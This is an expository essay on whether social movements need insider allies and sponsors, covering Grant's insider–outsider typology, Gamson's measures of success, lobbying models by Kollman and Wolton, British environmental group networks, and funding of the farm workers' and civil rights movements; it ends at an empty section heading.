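# Insider Allies and Outsider Pressure in the Success of Social Movements

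## What insiders, outsiders and success mean

A social movement is a sustained effort by ordinary citizens to change society, usually by changing what the state does. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, add that these citizens start with a deficit of political power, so their definition excludes business lobbies and doctors' associations, even politically active ones. Campaigners for women's suffrage, civil rights, gay rights and clean air mostly began as outsiders, meaning that they had no regular access to decision-makers. When they won, though, someone who did have access, such as a legislator, judge or civil servant, usually took the final step. Did these movements need insiders, and what did they give up for their help?

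One explanation of why a cause wins is that somebody with a vote, a budget or a professional title takes it up. Another is that marches and boycotts by outsiders leave those people little choice. Scholars also disagree about how much movements matter. Amenta and colleagues report that some researchers hold movements responsible for most important political change, while others think they rarely matter much compared with parties, institutions and other political actors. These disagreements are partly about facts, but a good part of them arises because writers use "insider", "success" and "needed" to mean different things.

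### Status and strategy

The usual terms, insider and outsider, come from British political science. Marsh, Toke and colleagues (2009), in *Policy Networks and the Distinction Between Insider and Outsider Groups*, trace them to the political scientist Wyn Grant, who proposed in 1978 to sort pressure groups by their relation to government. Government regards insider groups as legitimate and consults them regularly, while outsider groups either cannot get that recognition or do not want it.

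Grant then divided both classes into three types each. Among the insiders, "prisoner groups" cannot easily break with government because they depend on it for money or represent part of the public sector. "Low-profile" insiders work behind the scenes, while "high-profile" insiders also seek support from the press and the public to strengthen their position in private. Among the outsiders, "potential insiders" want recognition but have not yet gained it, "outsiders by necessity" lack the political skill to gain it, and "ideological outsiders" want changes so deep that regular consultation with the authorities would compromise them.

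These six labels classify groups by different criteria. "Prisoner group" describes a position that a group is stuck with, while "low-profile" describes how a group has decided to behave. Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin (1994), in *Interest Groups and Public Policy*, identified this as a conflation of status, the standing that government grants to a group, with strategy, the way the group chooses to press its case. They also distinguished consultation from bargaining and negotiation, and found an important divide between the few British groups with privileged status and the many in less influential positions. A group can follow every rule of insider conduct and still find that nobody in the ministry will bargain with it.

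The National Farmers' Union, the main organisation of farmers in England and Wales, shows status and strategy coming apart. Postwar governments negotiated farm subsidies with it in an "annual review", which is about as far inside as a pressure group gets. Farmers for Action, by contrast, made its name by blockading fuel depots in 2000. In *Pressure Groups* (2005), Grant noted increasing cooperation between the two organisations, and suggested that insider groups may become more willing to work with outsiders as the outsiders become more effective. He still classed the union as an insider. What had moved was its strategy. (Grant himself had reviewed his distinction a year earlier, in *Pressure Politics* (2004), where he conceded that changes in British politics had exposed it to new criticisms but thought that it kept some validity.)

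Any claim about what works has to distinguish a movement's strategy from its status. A movement can change its strategy quickly, but its status depends on government. If groups that lobby quietly win more often than groups that march, quiet lobbying may be the better method, or it may be the method used by groups that government already welcomes.

### Four kinds of insider

Grant's labels apply to groups, but arguments about gay rights or environmentalism are more often about particular people, such as the senator who introduced the bill or the psychiatrist who spoke up at the conference. An insider ally here means a person or body that has a recognised role in the institution a movement wants to change and works within it for the movement's aim.

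Elected politicians are the most visible of these allies. They can introduce and vote on bills, and they can lose their seats for doing so. Officials, including civil servants, regulators and judges, draft, interpret and enforce the rules. Amenta and colleagues point out that a regulatory agency can sometimes advance a mandate without new legislation.

Professionals and employees hold no public power, but they run the institutions that apply policy to people. *The Changing Patterns of Group Politics in Britain* (Grant, 2008) gives the example of the Howard League for Penal Reform, a small British group that could draw on magistrates, probation officers and prison visitors. Its supporters came from the "dissenting, reforming" part of the establishment and knew the prisons from their own work. Officials, professionals and employees who pursue a movement's goals from within their own institutions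 are called institutional activists.

Someone who belongs to the group a movement seeks to benefit is not necessarily an ally. A woman in the cabinet, for example, may or may not be a feminist. Amenta and colleagues warn against confusing the appointment of people who took part in a challenge with that of people who merely belong to its constituency.

Funders are an unusual case because a foundation or a rich donor usually has no role in the institution at issue and cannot sign, draft or enforce anything. A funder can still be a sponsor, meaning someone who gives a movement something it cannot easily replace, such as money, access, legislative time or public standing. A group that gets half its budget from one foundation therefore has a sponsor, even if nobody at the foundation has contact with ministers. A group that lives on ten thousand small subscriptions has supporters but no sponsor,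 because it could easily replace any one of them. *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) made this dependence on outside support a central subject of movement research.

British patient groups show how much a funder can matter without holding public office. Many campaign for the National Health Service to pay for a particular drug. Grant cites a survey in which 34 per cent of health consumer groups accepted private-sector sponsorship, a category that included drug companies, and reports that these companies had begun to fund projects with chosen groups instead of giving to charity more generally. Although a drug company cannot approve its own product for the health service, it can fund the organisation that speaks for the patients, who get a hearing on television that a manufacturer would not.

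### What counts as winning

William Gamson, an American sociologist, gave the definition of success that later researchers either use or argue with. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American groups, he used two criteria. The first was acceptance, meaning that a group's opponents came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the interests it claimed to represent. The second was new advantages, meaning that the people it spoke for gained something during the challenge or in its aftermath. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, describes the four outcomes Gamson got by combining these criteria.

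| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **No acceptance** | Pre-emption | Collapse |

Full response and collapse are what most people mean by winning and losing. The other two outcomes are more useful for understanding how insiders affect a movement. In co-optation, the authorities recognise the group, perhaps with a seat on a committee, but its constituents gain nothing. In pre-emption, the constituents gain something, but the authorities still don't recognise the group that demanded it. A friendly minister could produce either outcome, by offering the seat because she cannot deliver the law, or by passing the law and keeping the credit. Co-optation is also easy to mistake for progress from within, since the activists now attend meetings they weren't invited to before.

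The grid has well-known faults. Giugni observes that people in the same movement, even in the same organisation, often disagree about the goal, so one member may see a victory where another sees a sell-out. He adds that many consequences of movements are unintended. The grid also has no obvious place for preventing harm, which is the aim of much environmental campaigning. Giugni credits the Swiss political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi with addressing this by counting the prevention of "new disadvantages" alongside the winning of new advantages.

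Amenta and colleagues object to Gamson's test for new advantages, which required that a group mainly realise its goals. The Townsend Plan, an American movement of the 1930s, demanded pensions of $200 a month for the elderly and very quickly gained almost a million members. It did not win those pensions, but legislators it had endorsed significantly increased spending on old-age programmes. Amenta and colleagues prefer to judge a movement by the benefits it brings to the wider group, and by that standard the Townsend Plan had considerable influence, even though it failed by Gamson's.

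Another problem is that the grid records what people gained but not why they gained it. Amenta and colleagues cite the sociologist John Skrentny's work on the US Labor Department's affirmative action rules. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited from these rules although the organisations representing them had made little effort to obtain them. White ethnic groups sought the same benefits but failed because of how policymakers perceived them. Anyone who counted only gains would credit the first three groups' organisations with a success they had done little to seek.

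### Three claims in one sentence

"The movement needed insider allies" can mean at least three things, and writers slide between them.

The weakest version of the claim is that some official has to sign the law, cast the vote or hand down the ruling. This is true almost by definition, since, as Amenta and colleagues note, executives, legislators, administrators and judges make the key political decisions. Referendums are a partial exception where a country or state allows them. Proving that a senator's vote carried a bill does not show whether the senator led the movement or followed it.

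A more informative version of the claim is that allies acted before outside pressure was strong. Historians can check this against dates, and the Labor Department case seems to fit. But officials may act early because they expect pressure, or because another movement has already applied it. By the time the department extended its rules to Latinos and Asian Americans, black Americans had spent years protesting and bringing lawsuits. An early ally may also be unnecessary to a movement's success. A bill's passage may depend less on the first legislator to back it than on a committee chair who is persuaded late.

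People usually care about dependence, the counterfactual claim that the cause would have failed without a sponsor. Amenta and colleagues state the equivalent test for movements, which is to show that the benefits would not have appeared without the movement. An ally's contribution has to meet the same test, which is hard even in simple cases. In 1995 the oil company Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called a boycott, sales fell, and Shell gave way within weeks. Giugni uses this apparently clear outsider victory to show how uncertain such attributions are, because one cannot rule out in advance that a third party, such as a member of the political elite, caused the company to retreat.

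A claim that a movement depends on insider allies also needs to specify which allies and for what. A movement might need a sponsor but not the particular one it had, if another foundation or senator would have stepped in. It might need an ally to get a bill through committee but not to get the issue into the newspapers. Amenta and colleagues come close to a general claim of dependence when they write that challengers seeking new benefits "will typically need help or complementary action from like-minded state actors", though "typically" allows for exceptions. They also hold that state actors must see the movement as likely to advance or disrupt their own goals, so these actors may help more because an election is approaching than out of conviction.

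### Why success stories cannot settle it

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows from it. Oxygen is necessary for a fire but not sufficient. A sponsored movement that fails refutes the claim that sponsors are sufficient, but not the claim that they are necessary. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb lists the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the US constitution, among the failed aspirations of movements. The House of Representatives passed it in October 1971 and the Senate in March 1972, each by more than the required two-thirds, but it fell three states short of ratification. Amenta and colleagues think that a national American movement with far-reaching goals probably succeeds only with a combination of a favourable partisan balance, a place already on the agenda,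 strong organisation, credible arguments and an assertive strategy, such as punishing opponents at elections.

Most popular accounts of how movements win start from movements that won. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 movements succeed and all 20 had a sponsor. If 76 of the 80 that failed also had a sponsor, only four movements went without one. Since 80 per cent of all movements fail, those four would all fail by luck about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 to the fourth power), so the sponsors may have made no difference. If only 10 of the 80 had a sponsor, 70 movements went without one and all of them failed, which would happen by luck less than once in a million trials. A historian who studies only the winners can't tell these two cases apart, because all 20 winners had a sponsor in both.

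A study of successful movements can refute the claim that movements need sponsors to win, since one movement that won without a sponsor would be enough, but it cannot confirm the claim. Even if seventy movements without sponsors had failed, some doubt would remain, because foundations and politicians like to back causes that already look promising. Successful movements would then tend to have sponsors even if the sponsors did not cause their success.

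The academic literature has a milder form of the same bias. Amenta and colleagues examined 45 articles from leading sociology journals, which contained 54 analyses of movements or movement organisations. Five large American movements accounted for 31 of these analyses. Findings varied with the size of the movement. Only 3 of the 24 analyses of labour, black civil rights and feminism, the three movements with the most press coverage, found weak influence or none. Among the other 30 analyses, 13 found weak influence or none, and one found a negative effect. Gay rights and environmentalism are often used as examples in arguments about insiders, but three of the six analyses of environmentalism found only weak influence, as did two of the three on lesbian and gay movements.

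Amenta and colleagues recommend comparing a few historically similar movements that ended very differently, and using documents to trace whether a movement changed a leader's plans, the content of a bill, the votes of the representatives who decided its passage, or the way officials carried it out. Researchers could trace a sponsor's influence in the same way. They would have to include causes that had no sponsor, which are harder to find because fewer people kept their papers.

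## How groups choose between private lobbying and public pressure

Quiet lobbying can look effective because the groups that use it are well placed, and public campaigns can look effective because the causes that go public are popular. It therefore helps to know why a group chooses one method over the other.

Inside lobbying means trying to influence decision-makers directly, through meetings, advice, drafting and testimony. Outside lobbying means putting pressure on them through the public, with protests, petitions, media campaigns or advertising. Research on interest groups long assumed that groups with good access choose inside lobbying and groups without it have to rely on outside lobbying.

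### Widening the conflict

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a conflict depends on who joins it. Every fight has a few participants and an audience that is usually large enough to decide the result. Suppose three families complain about the smoke from a factory. As long as the dispute stays between them and the owner, the owner will probably win. If the whole town joins in, he may not. The winning side therefore wants to keep the conflict private, while the losing side wants to widen it.

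Widening a conflict is risky, though, because the people it draws in may join the other side. If the factory employs half the town, the families could end up worse off. Much depends on whether residents see the dispute as being about smoke or jobs.

Michael Lipsky, another American political scientist, asked how people with nothing to trade can influence officials. His article *Protest as a Political Resource* (1968) drew on the Harlem rent strikes of 1963 and 1964, in which tenants withheld rent to get their buildings repaired. The tenants had very little to offer city officials, so they had to influence them indirectly. In Lipsky's account, a protest succeeds when it attracts reporters, their coverage reaches third parties whose good opinion the officials need, and those third parties press the officials to act.

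Protest leaders have to keep their own members committed, give the press something to report, win over third parties and still have something to say to officials. These aims can conflict, since a speech that rouses members may frighten sympathisers. Officials can aim their response at the third parties and ignore the protesting tenants. An announcement about housing inspections may satisfy a sympathetic voter across the city, who will never find out whether the tenants' boiler was fixed.

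### Mobilising as a signal

Schattschneider and Lipsky explain why a weak group would want an audience, but politicians do not give way to every crowd. In *Outside Lobbying* (1998), Kollman explained their response in terms of information. He distinguished an issue's popularity (what people think about it) from its salience (how much they care). According to Gary McKissick's review of the book, Kollman thinks policymakers usually have a fairly clear idea of an issue's popularity but are much less certain of its salience. Salience matters to them because voters who care are more likely to act on their views at the next election. A group that gets people to write letters or fill a square gives policymakers evidence of salience.

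Mobilising can be evidence only if it is harder for some groups than for others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a concession is worth 10 to a group. Mobilising costs the group 4 if the public cares about the issue, because volunteers turn up unprompted, and 12 if it does not, because the group has to pay for everything. Now suppose a sponsor offers to pay 4 of the cost.

| | Cost to the group | Net gain if the politician concedes | Does it mobilise? |
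|---|---|---|---|
| **Public cares, no sponsor** | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| **Public does not care, no sponsor** | 12 | −2 | No |
| **Public cares, sponsor pays 4** | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| **Public does not care, sponsor pays 4** | 8 | 2 | Yes |

Without the sponsor, a group mobilises only if the public is concerned about its cause. A politician who initially saw a 30 per cent chance that the public cared can therefore raise her estimate to 100 per cent when she sees a demonstration. With the sponsor, groups mobilise whether or not the public is concerned, so the demonstration leaves her estimate at 30 per cent.

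If she doesn't know about the sponsor, she will go on conceding and will be wrong seven times out of ten. If she does know, and wants to concede only when the odds are at least even, she will concede less often. Mobilising then becomes less attractive to the group without public support, which still has to spend 8. With these numbers, the behaviour of both sides stabilises when she concedes to four demonstrations in five, because four-fifths of 10 is 8 and the group without public support breaks even. She now refuses a group with real public support a fifth of the time, because of the sponsor who meant to help it.

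A sponsor's effect on the signal depends on how much it pays and what the money is for. A payment of only 1 would do no harm, because a group without public support would still face a cost of 11. Money for legal research wouldn't weaken the signal either, since it doesn't make a square any easier to fill. But a sponsor can weaken the signal by paying for the appearance of public concern, which Americans call "astroturf" when little real concern lies behind it.

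Kollman tested his theory on Washington groups by interviewing more than 90 interest group leaders and policymakers, who worked on issues from the North American Free Trade Agreement to housing for the poor, and comparing the groups' positions and activities with opinion polls. Group leaders appealed to the public most often when they thought their position was already popular, though he found important exceptions. Kollman's earlier dissertation, based on more than 60 groups, likewise found that groups whose positions matched public opinion did more outside lobbying than others. This finding counts against the older view that groups campaign in public mainly to recruit members.

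It also complicates Schattschneider's argument. Losing in private may give a group a reason to go public, but many losing groups would find no public support. Kollman's correlation doesn't show how much the campaigns achieved, because elected politicians are more likely to favor popular positions anyway.

A weakness of the formal theory, which Kollman acknowledged, is that it treats salience as fixed before lobbying begins. In the theory, a campaign can reveal how much people care but cannot make them care more. McKissick points out that raising salience may often be the whole purpose of a campaign. Many movements begin with an indifferent public and need to change what people care about before there is any public concern to signal.

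### Promises and threats

*Lobbying, Inside and Out* (Wolton 2016) presents a formal model of a politician who, unlike Kollman's, is trying to learn about the groups rather than the voters. The three players are a politician who wants a reform, a group that also wants it, and a group that prefers things as they are. Each group knows how cheaply it could run a public campaign, but the politician does not. The groups can first spend money on inside lobbying, from which she learns something about their strength. She then decides how large a reform to propose, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (everything she wants). The opposing group decides whether to campaign against the bill. If it does, she can drop the bill, defend it alone or ask the supporting group for help.

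Suppose, for illustration, that opponents lose 0.2 by running a campaign, which halves a bill's chances if the politician defends it and kills the bill if she doesn't. Faced with a bill of size 0.4, they lose 0.4 if they stay quiet. If they campaign and she defends the bill, they expect to lose 0.2 from the bill and 0.2 from the campaign, which is also 0.4. So 0.4 is the largest reform that will pass without a campaign. If the politician loses 0.15 by defending a bill alone, proposing the full reform, of size 1, is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 to her. The compromise is worth 0.4, so she chooses it.

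If a supporting group shares the work, her cost falls to 0.075 and the full reform becomes worth 0.425 to her, so she now prefers to fight for it. She wanted the full reform all along, but she pursues it instead of a modest bill because the supporters promised to campaign.

The supporters may be worse off if the politician proposes the full bill. Suppose that the campaign costs them 0.25. They can expect 0.5 minus 0.25, or 0.25, from the fight, whereas the compromise would have given them 0.4 without a campaign. A strong group therefore has a reason to look weak. A weak group has a reason to reveal its weakness, because if the politician overestimates it, she will propose the full bill, ask for help that never comes and end up with no reform. Wolton finds that weak supporters sometimes spend money on inside lobbying to "plead poverty". In such cases, the supporters who spend more on inside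 lobbying get the smaller reform.

Opponents, by contrast, can win by threatening a campaign that they never run. Wolton (2016), in a summary for general readers, explains that a promise works only if the group keeps it, while a successful threat does not have to be carried out. A visible campaign by opponents is therefore a sign that they failed to change the bill. A threat can fail if the campaign would cost the opponents very little. If it cost only 0.1 in the example above, the politician would have to shrink her bill to 0.2 to keep them quiet, and she would do better to fight.

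Lobbying budgets are a poor guide to influence. Wolton notes that of the 25 groups that members of Congress and their staff considered most powerful in 1999, only 12 were among the top 25 for campaign contributions and only 4 for lobbying expenditure. The 2021 version of Wolton's *Lobbying, Inside and Out* associates inside spending with compromise and outside campaigning with comprehensive reform.

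Wolton's assumptions limit how far his model applies to social movements. His 2016 paper treats outside lobbying as issue advertising and explicitly leaves out grassroots mobilisation, such as the campaign that played a role in President Obama's rejection of the Keystone XL oil pipeline. The 2021 abstract does include grassroots mobilisation. More importantly, the politician in the model wants the reform from the start, so she is already an insider ally. The model can explain why such an ally would be bolder with a movement behind her, but not how a movement could convert an opponent or put a neglected issue on the agenda. Wolton leaves agenda-setting to future work.

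Even with those limits, the model shows that a group may campaign publicly after winning the private argument, because its ally in office now needs help with a bigger bill. A public campaign can also mean that the group lost that argument, which is the only explanation a natural reading of Schattschneider suggests.

### What each route costs the other

In these models, only a group's budget limits how much it can do of each kind of lobbying. In practice, using one kind can make the other harder. For example, a ministry might show an environmental group a draft regulation in confidence, and the group might find it weak. If the group publishes the draft, the ministry may never show it another. If it keeps quiet, its members won't know there is anything to protest until the regulation is nearly final.

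Officials have understandable reasons for making a group's access depend on its behavior. *Who Lobbies Whom?*, a theoretical paper on interest groups and hired lobbyists, describes how the promise of future access can induce groups to tell policymakers the truth, at least on issues that often attract public attention. But a minister who can end a group's access may also be able to discourage criticism, not only dishonesty.

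British environmental groups described these pressures in interviews for *It's Not Just Structural* (Saunders, Nadel and Walley, 2025). One interviewee said the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds had always been wary of encouraging its supporters to attend events held by Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for blocking streets. A worker at another organisation said it had been carefully moving away from the radical part of the movement to win conservative support. Some groups also worry about their members, many of whom apparently joined for attractive places to visit and free parking.

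Public pressure can put a group's finances at risk as well as its access. In the early 1990s Friends of the Earth took part in direct action against a motorway through Twyford Down, in southern England. It withdrew because legal action threatened its finances, and therefore all its other campaigns. Local residents and younger protesters, who had less to lose, carried on.

Outsiders may also keep their distance because, as Saunders and colleagues note, they may regard insiders as compromised. Grant's "ideological outsiders" avoid regular consultation for much the same reason. When a radical group allies with a respectable one, the radical group can lose members and the respectable one can lose meetings with officials.

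Wolton's reasoning implies another disadvantage of silence, although he does not discuss it. A threat of public opposition works only if officials believe it. An insider group that would never criticise the government in public has given up that threat, so officials may listen politely and change nothing. Grant's "high-profile" insiders, who court the press while they negotiate, can be seen as trying to keep both their access to officials and the threat of public opposition.

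### Who uses which route

If these costs were very high, most groups would specialise. *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy* (Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do, using data on climate policy networks in Czechia, Finland, Ireland and Sweden, where competition for access to decision-makers varies considerably. The study covered the full set of organisations involved in climate policy, not only interest groups. It examined whether an organisation's methods resembled those of the organisations it worked with, and those of organisations that shared its policy views.

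In all four countries studied, organisations tended to use the same methods as their partners and like-minded organisations. An organisation's type was a poor guide to its methods. In a summary of the study, Wagner and colleagues explain that environmental groups such as Greenpeace both lobby and demonstrate, while fossil fuel companies both lobby and run media campaigns. They suggest that partners may pool resources or plan joint action, and that organisations may learn from others who share their views.

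The study is good evidence against classing all companies as insiders and all campaigners as outsiders. It is weaker evidence about access itself, because an environmental group in Sweden may be very well connected. A group that likes demonstrations may resemble its partners because it learned from them, or because it picked partners who also like demonstrations. Either way, treating each group's strategy as a private decision about its own resources is incomplete.

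Saunders and colleagues interviewed 49 British environmental campaigners between December 2022 and November 2024 and surveyed environmental organisations in London. They compared the results with data that Saunders had collected in 2002–03. Of the 279 organisations they approached, 66 completed the whole survey. Each organisation could name up to fifteen others it had recently collaborated with.

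The survey divided groups into three classes by their tactics. The 3 insiders were official government consultees that used no other tactics except, in some cases, media work. The 15 outsiders were not consultees and used disruptive tactics such as blockades or boycotts. The 47 "thresholders" combined consultation with activities ranging from leafleting to marches, and sometimes with disruption.

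Nearly three-quarters of the groups combined methods, but this is only weak evidence against the old assumption because the middle category is very broad. A consultee that hands out leaflets or plants trees counts as a thresholder, and so does one that also blocks roads. The survey also gives the assumption some support, because groups with more moderate tactics tended to have closer relations with the national government. Saunders and colleagues think that a group's tactics affect how open the government is to it, and that its experience of the government affects its tactics.

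Between 2002–03 and 2023–24, the share of thresholders' working ties directed to other thresholders fell from 86 to 61 per cent, while the share directed to insiders rose from 12 to 33 per cent and the share to outsiders from 2 to 5 per cent. By 2023–24, insiders and outsiders had also begun to name each other directly, having earlier been connected only through thresholders.

Saunders and colleagues attribute this to frustration with government inaction on climate change. In 2002–03, more groups had friendly relations with the government and so had more to lose by associating with radicals. Twenty-one years later, many campaigners thought that such relations achieved little, so groups had less to lose. This fits the idea that groups give up alliances to keep their access to government, and stop doing so when access loses its value. Some established organisations nevertheless moved further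 from direct action after new laws restricted protest.

The new pattern is based on small numbers. Only four of the thresholders' ties, or 5 per cent, went to outsiders. Only one of the three insiders named any collaborators, and just one of its nine ties was to an outsider. The network had also become sparser, with an average of 0.33 links per organisation compared with 0.64 in the earlier data. The interviews, in which campaigners were more willing than before to support a division of labour, are probably better evidence of a change than the network data.

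One interviewee described the ideal division as groups like Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil setting the agenda and "groups like us" following with "the right insider influencing". Whether radicals help moderates in this way is a separate question, but a movement may need different methods at different times, and framing the choice as inside or outside tends to obscure this.

### Protest first, testimony later

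Scott Ganz and Sarah Soule looked for such a sequence in the US Congress. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* describes their data on environmental protection hearings in the House of Representatives from 1988 to 2014, including every organisation that testified. Some hearings consider a specific bill, while others explore a subject or investigate a problem. Ganz and Soule expected environmental groups to appear more often at hearings on specific bills, because legislators drafting a bill need expertise.

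Ganz and Soule found that, on average, about one more environmental group testified at hearings on a bill than at other hearings. The difference was larger for environmental groups than for other kinds of organisation. Two hearings of the same committee in 2011 illustrate the pattern. In July, it considered bills on the conservation of tigers, rhinos, apes and turtles, and four of the six witnesses came from organisations that Ganz and Soule counted as part of the environmental movement. They defined the movement broadly enough to include one of the four, Safari Club International, which is a hunters' association. In September, the committee discussed oil production in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge without considering a bill. The witnesses included an environmental group, a labour union and a logistics company for the oil industry.

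Ganz and Soule conclude that expertise gives these groups privileged access when Congress writes laws. The hearings show access, but they don't show that the testimony changed a bill. Legislators choose the witnesses and can pick people who will say what they want to hear. Conservationists are also more likely to testify in support of a bill to protect tigers than a proposal to drill for oil, regardless of their expertise.

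Ganz and Soule also argue that protest matters earlier, when it draws attention to neglected issues. Their data on testimony cannot test this claim, but a draft study of Congress by Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) offers some support. They found that the environmental movement had a direct effect on agenda-setting activity but not on the passage of laws. Congressional attention to environmental issues was associated with more laws, so the movement may have affected legislation indirectly.

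Soule draws a stronger lesson in *It takes more than mass protests to drive change*, a Stanford University article about the research. She says that lasting change requires "a seat at the table", and that Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against economic inequality, might have achieved more if it had included organisations with access to the political and economic system. She may be right, but the study covered only organisations that testified, so it cannot establish this.

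## What sponsors give a movement and when they arrive

Besides the seat at the table that Soule recommends, sponsors can give a movement money, legislative time, expertise, public standing and protection from the police. Scholars agree that all of these are useful, but disagree about whether sponsors provide them early enough to explain why a movement grows, or only once it is already growing.

### What each kind of help does

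McCarthy and Zald begin with a puzzle that the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965. People who would benefit from a movement's victory will do so whether or not they worked for it, so few have a reason to do the work. Money helps because an organisation can pay someone to do it. McCarthy and Zald expect organisations with larger incomes to hire more professionals, since lobbying, accounting and fund-raising take skill. The sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg studied American pro-choice groups over time. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university teaching slides, summarises her work as showing that paid professionals help organisations survive bad periods but also move them towards more conventional tactics.

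Much of the money comes from what McCarthy and Zald call "conscience constituents", people who support an organisation without standing to benefit directly from its success. They usually have more to give than the beneficiaries, but they also care about many other things and may move on to a different cause next year. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a civil rights organisation, had local chapters throughout the early 1960s, but at its peak its main income came from such donors, who had little contact with the chapters.

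Sponsors can give a movement time in the legislature, which money cannot buy. Britain's Abortion Law Reform Association had campaigned since 1936, and several backbench MPs had introduced bills for it. These bills failed, partly because backbenchers get only a few hours of debate and opponents can keep talking until the time runs out. In 1966 the Liberal MP David Steel came third in the ballot that gives backbenchers a chance to legislate, and chose abortion as his subject. The Labour government was officially neutral, but it gave the bill extra time, and the bill became law in 1967.

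Expertise is easier to buy, at least in part. A movement can hire a good lawyer, but it will struggle to hire someone who knows which office is drafting a rule and how late an objection would still count. Hiring outside experts can also reduce a movement's standing. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) argued for years about whether black or white lawyers should fight its cases. Black lawyers had more symbolic value, while white lawyers, especially in the early days, had better training. W. E. B. Du Bois, a founder of the organisation, thought winning in court mattered more.

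A sponsor can give a movement standing by vouching for people whom officials would otherwise ignore. McCarthy and Zald note, however, that an organisation made up only of well-placed sympathisers has trouble claiming to speak for the people it wants to help.

Protection from repression is perhaps the hardest of these things for a movement to provide for itself. In March 1966, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing in Delano, California, where farm workers were striking against grape growers. The county sheriff said he had arrested picketers to prevent trouble. Senator Robert Kennedy suggested that the sheriff and the district attorney spend the lunch break reading the Constitution. Kennedy had no authority over a county sheriff, but arresting picketers probably became riskier once a senator was watching.

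### Two farm workers' unions, then a third

*Insurgency of the Powerless* (1977), by the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Charles Perrow, is an influential comparison of two attempts to organise Californian farm workers. The National Farm Labor Union tried between 1946 and 1952 and failed, but the United Farm Workers, whose campaign from 1965 to 1972 included the Delano strike, won contracts with the grape growers in 1970.

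Jenkins and Perrow argued that the workers' grievances and the unions' efforts were too similar across the periods to explain the difference. They coded entries in the index of the *New York Times* to see how government, trade unions and liberal organisations behaved towards farm workers in each period. In the 1960s liberal groups and organised labour gave steady support. The federal government had earlier helped the growers by admitting Mexican contract labourers who could replace strikers, but it was now divided and closer to neutral. Congress let the contract labour programme end in 1964, a year before the Delano strike. The union's most effective tactic was a boycott of grapes, which depended on clergy, students and trade unionists in distant cities.

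This is good evidence that the political setting mattered, but comparing two unions more than a decade apart can't isolate the effect of sponsorship. The later union could also copy the civil rights movement, for instance, which had shown the country how to run a boycott.

Marshall Ganz, who had worked for the United Farm Workers, found a comparison that removes this problem. In 1959 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, set up the Agricultural Workers Organizing Committee. The committee had more resources than Cesar Chavez's organisation, which became the United Farm Workers, and it operated in the same state in the same years. It failed to unionise the farms, although its Filipino members began the Delano strike that made Chavez famous. Ganz's *Resources and Resourcefulness* (2000), abstracted in the reading list *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*,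 credits Chavez's success to better strategy, which came from leaders with better information, stronger motivation and more skill at finding new approaches. Wells and Villarejo (2004) also complain that accounts of the Californian farm workers attribute too much to the environment and too little to strategy.

A former organiser may be inclined to credit organisers, but the comparison shows that a rich sponsor was not enough. It doesn't show that sponsors were unnecessary, because both organisations of the 1960s worked in the friendlier climate that Jenkins and Perrow described, and nobody knows what Chavez would have achieved without it in 1948.

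### Which came first in the civil rights movement

McCarthy and Zald argued that outside resources matter to movements in general. They were willing to assume that any society always has enough discontent to supply a movement if the movement is well organised and can draw on the resources of some established elite. If discontent is roughly constant, it can't explain why a movement grows in one decade and not in another, whereas a change in resources can.

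Their example is Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Older people needed help with medical bills, but that need did not lead them to form a lobby. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO organised them after legislation was already before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that they were not complaining. McCarthy and Zald thought that something similar lay behind much of the activism of the 1960s, when individuals, churches, foundations, businesses and government all gave more. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society calls explanations that stress elite sponsors the "political organizer model" and contrasts them with the "political process model", in which the crucial resources come from the movement's own grassroots.

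The best-known statement of the second model is sociologist Doug McAdam's *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982). McAdam argued that black churches, black colleges and local NAACP chapters supplied the leaders, meeting places and early funds of the civil rights movement. In the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, for example, congregations raised money and helped run the car pools that got people to work. Large outside donations came after protests like this one had made the news, so McAdam concluded that sponsors had reacted to the movement rather than created it.

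He objected to the idea that elites set the movement going, but he did not deny that outside conditions helped it. The decline of cotton farming and the migration of black southerners to northern cities, where they could vote, had already made the federal government more responsive before 1955. Money that arrived in 1962, after the movement had begun, could still have helped win a law in 1964.

Jenkins then tested the argument with Craig Eckert. Their *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986) extended McAdam's newspaper-based series of protest events and compared it with funding data. According to *Organizational Issues*, they found that mobilisation came before external funding, and that funding fell after 1973, when disruption had already declined. Jenkins and Abigail Halcli later studied foundation giving to movements between 1953 and 1990. They concluded that it was "overwhelmingly reactive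 to indigenous protest activism" (quoted in *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*).

The Ford Foundation, then the largest in the United States, began making grants relating to African Americans on a large scale only after the civil rights movement had won its two greatest legislative victories, the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in August 1965. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Big Philanthropy and Social Justice*, these grants rose from 2.5 per cent of Ford's spending on domestic programmes in 1965 to 40 per cent in 1970.

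Some foundations did give money earlier, though. Ford itself gave the NAACP a small amount from 1952 on, and the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, had financed it decades before that. In 1953 two foundations began paying for voter education work at Highlander, a training centre for activists in Tennessee. Rosa Parks attended a workshop there in the summer of 1955, a few months before her arrest set off the Montgomery boycott. Payments of this kind would barely show on a graph of total grants. Jenkins and Eckert's data make it very unlikely that foundations started the movement, but are less useful for judging whether a few thousand dollars at the right moment made a difference.

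### Where the grants went

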